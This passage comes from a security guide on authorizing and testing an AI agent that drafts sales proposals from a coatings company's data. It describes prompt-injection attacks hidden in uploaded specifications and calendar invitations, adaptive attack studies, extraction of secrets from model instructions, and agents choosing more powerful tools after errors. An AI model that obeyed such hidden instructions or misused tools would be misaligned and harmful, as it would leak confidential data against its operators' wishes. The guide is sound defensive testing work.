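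A tool can make a thousand lookups that are each legitimate but together retrieve more data than any one person or program should have. Surapani and colleagues call limits on this total "aggregation bounds" and consider them the least satisfied of their seven requirements for authorizing agents. Of the ten families of security mechanisms they compared, two partially addressed the problem, and none calculated a limit on total use from what the task required. They conclude that only an audit after the fact can detect such violations.

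Limiting lookups within one task is fairly easy. If a proposal covers three products, the enforcement point can refuse a lookup for a fourth. A limit across tasks is harder because the company has to decide when the count resets. If it resets daily, a slow intruder can continue the next day. If it never resets, a long-serving salesperson eventually can't look up anything new. An intruder with several credentials can also divide the lookups among them so that each count looks normal.

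Counting records also doesn't measure what somebody can work out from them. If one document tool provides density and another provides solids content, each tool's count will look normal, even though the two fields together reveal more about the recipe than either does alone. Agents make this more likely because people use them to combine information from different sources.

Database researchers have studied a similar problem for decades, but Surapani and colleagues caution that the standard remedies don't transfer directly. For example, adding small random errors to statistics can hide individual records, but a datasheet with a randomly altered drying time is useless.

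So the coatings company can't rely on software to detect when a person or tool has read too much in total. It can expose only fields whose complete contents it could tolerate losing, as it did for proposals. The owner of the formulas can also review, every few months, which fields each person and tool has read across all systems.

### Responding to a suspected theft

When an alarm looks real, the coatings company should do the following, starting the later steps before the earlier ones are finished if different people can work on them:

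1. Stop the integration.
2. Revoke its credentials at the systems that issued them.
3. Replace any secrets found in the exposed data.
4. Establish what the intruder read.
5. Notify the people affected.

#### Stopping and revoking

The enforcement point should have a switch that blocks every call from the document tool. Someone must have the authority to use it at night without a meeting. Salespeople also need a template for writing urgent proposals by hand, or there will be strong pressure to keep the tool running. Cursor temporarily disabled services "well beyond what the evidence required", which disrupted some features, and restored each service once it was safe.

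Neither the switch nor deleting a stolen credential from the tool's settings stops a thief who uses the credential directly, so the company has to revoke it with the issuer, as with the keys exposed in the OpenCode breach. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) describes how attackers used a leaked key that was still active to steal tokens for the code-hosting service GitHub. The key belonged to LiteLLM, software that connects programs to AI models. The attackers then published a malicious release that steals credentials and installs a backdoor.

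Revocation may not take effect everywhere at once. Some APIs verify a token's signature and expiry without checking with the authorization server, so they will accept a revoked 15-minute token until it expires. The company should also revoke the refresh token and block the tool at those APIs. Surapani and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to cancel everything that depends on a withdrawn permission, including pending calls, cached data and work that one agent has passed to another.

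#### Replacing exposed secrets

The intruder may have found other credentials in the stolen data. Cloudflare, an internet-services company affected by the Drift thefts, searched its compromised data and found 104 of its API tokens. It saw no suspicious activity involving them but replaced them all. Cursor replaced the highest-risk credentials first. The coatings company would replace a key to the core database before a key to the label printer, unless the label-printing program can also read the formulas.

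#### Establishing what the intruder read

The company should copy a server's logs before rebuilding it. The entries for the stolen credential show which records and fields were retrieved with it, and the database's log can reveal reads that bypassed the enforcement point. Google Threat Intelligence Group advised Drift's customers to investigate every connected system for unauthorized access, because an intruder may have moved from the first system to others.

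Early findings are often too narrow. According to David, Fireworks initially had no evidence that the attacker had reached customers' models or datasets. A month later, it reported that datasets and incomplete model weights had been reached for a limited set of accounts, and that there had been a second intrusion. The coatings company should describe its first findings as provisional and keep looking for a second way in before switching the tool back on.

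#### Notifying people

A company shouldn't wait until it has finished investigating a breach to report it. Under GDPR, it generally has 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It may also have to notify a supplier whose confidential resin formula was in the affected records.

The notice should help its readers act. Cursor sent affected customers a list of the keys to replace and asked the services that had issued those keys to revoke them. WorkOS warned customers to verify unexpected requests, because a fraudster could use details from real conversations to sound convincing.

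The coatings company may depend on a vendor to tell it about a breach. The Drift attacker took Cloudflare's data between 12 and 17 August 2025, and The Record reports that Salesforce and Salesloft notified Cloudflare on 23 August. The contract with any vendor that holds the company's credentials should therefore set a deadline for reporting a suspected breach and name someone to call at night.

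## Testing whether the limits hold

Somebody at the coatings company has to approve the connection before salespeople start using it. An acceptance test checks whether the system actually behaves as described in the data specification, database view, list of tools and policies, which the approver will already have seen.

### The acceptance test

The company should run the test on a copy of the system that contains invented formulas. Each forbidden field in the copy holds a unique marker, such as "MARKER-0417", so a tester can search for it in the model's context, the drafts and the logs. The tester shouldn't be the programmer who built the connection.

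| Attempt | Expected refusal | Layer that should refuse | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Forbidden field:** read the raw materials of MX-410 with the tool's database account | "Permission denied" | Database | Database log and the account's permissions |
| **Another customer's record:** request customer 1188 with a token for customer 1187 | The same error as for a customer who doesn't exist | Customer API | Token's contents and API log |
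| **Unlisted tool:** call `run_query` by name | "Unknown tool" | Tool server | The call, the reply and the server's tool list |
| **Expired token:** repeat a successful customer lookup 20 minutes later | "Token expired" | Customer API | Expiry time and time of refusal |
| **Hostile sentence:** upload a specification that asks for raw materials | No marker in the model's context or the draft | Enforcement point | Specification, context, call log and draft |
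| **Direct call:** contact the laboratory's system from the tool's server, avoiding the enforcement point | No connection | Network rules | Firewall log and the laboratory system's log |
| **Bulk request:** look up 301 different products in a day | Refusal of the 301st, and an alarm | Enforcement point | Record count, alarm time and response time |

Each attempt should break only one rule. If the tester asks for another customer's record with a token that has also expired, the refusal may come from the expiry check, and the tester won't learn whether the customer check works. The tester should also pair each attempt with a matching request that is allowed, such as one for customer 1187 with the same token, and confirm that it succeeds. Otherwise a broken tool that refuses every request would pass all seven tests.

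The test has to put the hostile sentence in the specification, because an attacker would send it that way. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that one version of GPT-5.6 failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into a chat, but on 3.77% of those hidden in material that an agent processes. A tester who only types attacks into the chat could badly underestimate the risk.

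When testing the unlisted tool, the tester should also make the permitted tools return errors, because ToolPrivBench found that errors often lead models to choose more powerful tools.

Surapani and colleagues suggest another test for cancelled permissions. A user lets an agent query a database for an hour but withdraws permission after 45 minutes, and the agent tries again at minute 50. The system should allow the queries made before the withdrawal and refuse the later one, even if the agent has kept a copy of its credential. The tester should also withdraw permission while a query is running.

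### Testing each layer alone

If the model ignores the hostile sentence, the test passes without checking the enforcement point. The tester should therefore repeat the test, replacing the model with a short script that always makes the forbidden call, as a completely misled model would.

The tester then switches off all the layers except one, repeats the seven attempts, and does the same for each of the others. With five layers (tool server, enforcement point, customer API, database and network rules), that makes 35 short runs. Not every layer should stop every attempt, so the company should write down the expected results first. In the coatings company's case, the runs would reveal some uneven protection:

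- **Raw materials in the formulation table.** The database refuses to return them. If its permissions are wrong, the enforcement point still removes the field.
- **Raw materials in a laboratory report.** Only the enforcement point removes them, because the laboratory's old system has no field permissions.
- **Another of J. Moreno's customers.** The customer API refuses because the token names one customer. The database's row rule alone would return the record, since Moreno may see it.
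- **The 301st product.** Only the enforcement point counts the lookups.

The approver now knows that one mistake in the enforcement point would expose the laboratory's formulas. The company can accept that risk or have a nightly job copy only the approved report fields to a separate store.

A test of the whole system can hide weaknesses in some defences because another defence makes up for them. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets in a model's instructions and had an AI attacker try to extract them. With every defence switched on, none of 5,000 attacks got anything out. When they removed only the filter that checks the model's answers, 23 of 5,000 attacks did get something out, though none revealed a secret.

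Where a check sits also affects what it can decide. Surapani and colleagues describe a calendar invitation with hidden text that asks an assistant to email the user's salary to an outsider. A check at the email service receives a valid token and an outside address. Without more information, it must either block all outside email or let this message through. A check that follows the whole task can compare the email with the user's request, which was only for a summary of meetings. It can then block the email without identifying the hidden text as hostile. But it can't stop a call that bypasses it, so the company needs both kinds of check.

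### What a clean result proves

Suppose the tester uploads 300 different hostile specifications and no marker gets out. If the trials are independent and the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 300 clean results is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%, meaning that a system with a higher rate would produce 300 clean results less than 5% of the time.

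The true rate could still be zero. But if all 200 daily proposals carried the same risk as the test specifications, a rate of 1% would mean two failures a day. A handy approximation for the upper bound is 3 divided by the number of clean trials:

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound | Failures this still allows at 200 proposals a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 every 5 working days |
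| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every 50 working days |
| 150,000 | 0.002% | 1 a year |

Most customers aren't attackers, so the actual number of failures should be much lower. However, 300 trials provide less evidence if they resemble each other. The company might learn little more from repeating ten hostile sentences 30 times each than from running ten trials, and ten trials without a failure can only put an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate.

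In published results, repeated attacks succeed less often than they would if each attempt were independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a strong attack on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38% with ten and 99% with 100. The rates are probably lower because some situations are much easier to attack than others.

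These statistics are for models, whose behaviour varies. A database permission works the same way every time, so repeating one forbidden request 300 times adds nothing. The company can instead test every case with a script that requests each of the 106 forbidden fields, then looks up each of the 37,500 unreleased products. At one a second, the product lookups take about ten and a half hours. If every request fails, the company knows, rather than estimates, that this account can't use this lookup to read an unreleased product under the current settings.

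### Attackers who adapt

A real attacker can look at a refusal, change the wording and try again. The 1% bound doesn't cover this, because it applies only to attacks like those in the test.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users try to get around a model's own rules. In the originally reported tests, almost no attacks succeeded against most of these defences. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, over 90% succeeded against most of the defences. Two defences that relied on careful prompting let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but over 95% of the adapted ones.

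Other studies found the same pattern with smaller differences. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against all eight defences tested. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a test on a small model in which the average success rate of the best attack on each defence rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones.

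Deep and colleagues' experiment shows that a short test can be misleading. After 250 attacks on each defence that relied on a model, all of these defences had leaked something, but none had leaked all three secrets. The attacker kept revising its approach, making ten attacks per round, and every one of these defences eventually leaked all three, the first in round 39 and the last in round 277. Most did so after a long period in which the attacker made almost no progress. A tester who stopped after a day might have approved the defence that lasted longest.

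The test recorded no leaks past the filter on the model's answers in 15,000 attacks. However, both the filter and the scoring looked for exact text, so a reworded or encoded secret could have passed the filter without counting as a leak. Some of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for checking such defences. But their main recommendation, to enforce limits in ordinary software, fits the Redpanda results.

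People are good at finding new attacks too. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5% per attempt. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so the participants weren't running out of ideas. The rates are probably higher than an outsider would achieve, because participants could see the agent's conversation beforehand and a customer of the coatings company couldn't.

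Most successful attacks in the competition also had to leave no sign in the agent's final answer. The coatings tester should therefore check the call log as well as the proposal.

Newer models resist these attacks better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 2.3%. In a more general test with 15 attempts, attacks still succeeded 2.0% of the time. Willison (2026) discusses an AI assistant that withstood 6,000 attempts. He accepts that training has made attacks much harder, but still advises against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage. That advice applies here because disclosing a formula to a customer can't be undone.

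The company should give one or two skilled testers the design and the refusal log, and let them revise their attacks over a fixed period, perhaps a week. The test report should state these conditions with the results. It should also list results by type of harm, as CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* recommends. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average across five harmful tasks, but the rate varied widely between tasks. The harms also differ in severity, since one leaked formula would hurt the coatings company more than 20 misleading paragraphs about primer.

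### False refusals, delay and workarounds

A tool that refuses every request would pass every security test, so the false refusal rate, the share of legitimate requests that a system wrongly refuses, matters too. Surapani and colleagues complain that studies almost always leave it out. The coatings company can measure it by rerunning 300 old proposals. If the tool wrongly refuses 6 of them, or 2%, salespeople can expect about four failures a day. Even if it refuses none, the earlier calculation implies that there could still be two a day.

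The tester should measure delay from the salesperson's request to the finished file, because the policy checks are quick but waiting for a chemist to approve a search may take hours. The tester should also send many doubtful requests at once, since an attacker could try to overload the checks, and somebody might then switch them off to speed up proposals.

Workarounds are harder to see because they happen outside the system. The company can compare the number of proposals that customers received with the number in the tool's log. If salespeople sent 200 on a day when the tool produced 170, it should ask how they wrote the other 30. They may have written them by hand or used an outside chatbot.

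The approver should set limits for false refusals, delays and proposals that bypass the tool before seeing the results, because a team close to its launch date may otherwise accept almost any figure. For example, the company might accept up to 1% false refusals and a median delay of two seconds, and investigate if more than 5% of proposals bypass the tool.

### The seven requirements

The acceptance test covers one company's tool. For a broader check, Surapani and colleagues list seven requirements for authorizing agents and use them to rate two arrangements a company could deploy today: the Model Context Protocol combined with OAuth, and Bedrock Agents, an Amazon platform for running agents. They based the ratings on documentation, not on audits of working systems.

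| Requirement | MCP with OAuth | Bedrock Agents | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attributability:** every call traces back to a person | Partial | Substantial | Tracing calls across companies that each check only their own part |
| **Explicit delegation:** a permission names the operations, records and time it covers | Substantial | Partial | Turning an ordinary request into limits that a service can check |
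| **Attenuation:** no agent passes on more access than it received | None | None | Proving this between systems that describe permissions differently |
| **Aggregation bounds:** total data use stays within what the task needs | None | None | Calculating and enforcing any such limit |
| **Temporal validity:** permission ends when the task does | Substantial | Substantial | Linking expiry to the task instead of the clock |
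| **Runtime enforcement:** separate software checks every call | Substantial | Substantial | A standard way to ensure that no call avoids the check |
| **Tamper-resistant audit:** records are reliable and name a responsible person | Partial | Substantial | Combining several companies' logs without exposing private data |

Neither arrangement fully meets any requirement. A vendor that supports MCP or runs on Bedrock has therefore answered only some of the approver's questions.

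Surapani and colleagues consider attributability and runtime enforcement essential even for one agent with fixed tools inside one company, and they consider audit important for compliance. They treat the other four as less urgent in that case because few parties pass permissions to each other. This seems right for attenuation but too relaxed for aggregation bounds, because somebody could collect the coatings company's data for months through a single tool, without a second agent.

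### The pre-deployment checklist

The review also has a checklist of eight questions. Each answer needs evidence, such as a policy, a log excerpt or a test result. In plainer words, the questions are:

1. Can the system trace every important call to a named person, without somebody piecing the trail together by hand?
2. Can a reviewer read the permissions that a second agent receives, and are they narrower than the first agent's?
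3. After the model has read outside text, does an attempt to write, send or pay face an extra check?
4. Does cancelling a task stop calls that are already under way?
5. Does any permission depend on the model truthfully describing its own purpose?
6. Can a non-expert tell from an approval request what they would be allowing?
7. Can a user challenge a completed action, and does the log contain enough to settle the dispute?
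8. Could two permitted tools together reveal more than the task needs, and does anything limit this?

Surapani and colleagues think most deployments can't yet answer questions 5 and 8 satisfactorily. The coatings company can answer question 5 well, because the user's identity comes from the signed-in session and the customer comes from a menu. Question 8 is harder, but a chemist can test it by reading a datasheet and a laboratory report on the same product and trying to work out the recipe.

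### OWASP's list for agentic applications

OWASP, a community that publishes free security guidance, released a list of the ten main risks for agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) links many of the entries to real incidents, such as EchoLeak for the first entry. The descriptions below follow Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*.

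| Risk | Test at the coatings company |
|---|---|
| **Goal hijack:** hostile text redirects the agent | Hostile sentence |
| **Tool misuse:** the agent uses legitimate tools harmfully | Unlisted tool and bulk request |
| **Identity and privilege abuse:** somebody exploits borrowed access | Another customer's record and expired token |
| **Supply chain:** an outside tool or update is compromised | Check each product and version against the inventory |
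| **Unexpected code execution:** text ends up running as code | Confirm that no tool can run commands |
| **Memory and context poisoning:** false or hostile text gets into stored material | Plant a hostile passage in the search index |
| **Insecure communication between agents:** somebody fakes or alters a message | Send the proposal writer a value outside its fixed list |
| **Cascading failures:** one fault spreads | Stop the policy service and confirm that calls stop too |
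| **Exploiting human trust:** a person approves something unsafe | Put a marker in a draft and see whether the salesperson notices |
| **Rogue agents:** an agent acts outside its purpose | Make a call without a task and time the shutdown |

The list adds several tests that an approver might not derive from the seven requirements, particularly for outside software and for people who trust a polished draft. It has no separate entry for collecting too much data through permitted requests, which the review covers under aggregation bounds. An approver can use the list to check for missing tests and the requirements to judge the design.

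Vendors often match their products to the risks on the list. Microsoft, for example, names the features that address each one. This mapping identifies controls but doesn't measure how well they work, so the buyer should also ask for test results.

### When to test again

An approval applies only to the system that the company tested, because changing a model's environment can matter as much as changing the model. VentureBeat reports that in tests, an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

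| Change | What could go wrong | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model or version | It follows text that the old one ignored | Hostile sentence, adaptive attacks and old proposals |
| New tool | It combines with an existing tool to reveal or send out data | All seven attempts and checklist question 8 |
| New field | It reveals more alongside the existing fields | Forbidden-field test and the owner's review |
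| New vendor | Data and credentials go somewhere new | Inventory, token tests and direct call |
| New template | It includes a hidden spreadsheet or needs more data | Finished-file checks and old proposals |

Switching to a cheaper model needs particular care. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* found that attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way around. A clean test result from the stronger model is therefore weak evidence that its replacement will resist attacks.

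Some changes happen without anyone at the company approving them, such as when a vendor rewrites a tool's description. Surapani and colleagues suggest tying an agent's credentials to a fingerprint of its model, instructions and tools, so that any change cancels the credentials until somebody approves the new version. More simply, the coatings company can run a nightly program that compares the current model version, instructions, tool descriptions, database view and templates with the approved ones, and stops the tool if anything differs.

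This won't catch a vendor that changes a model without changing its version name, so the company should rerun the seven attempts every month. A script can do most of this. The company should also repeat the adaptive test at least once a year, because attackers will find new methods even if the tool stays the same.
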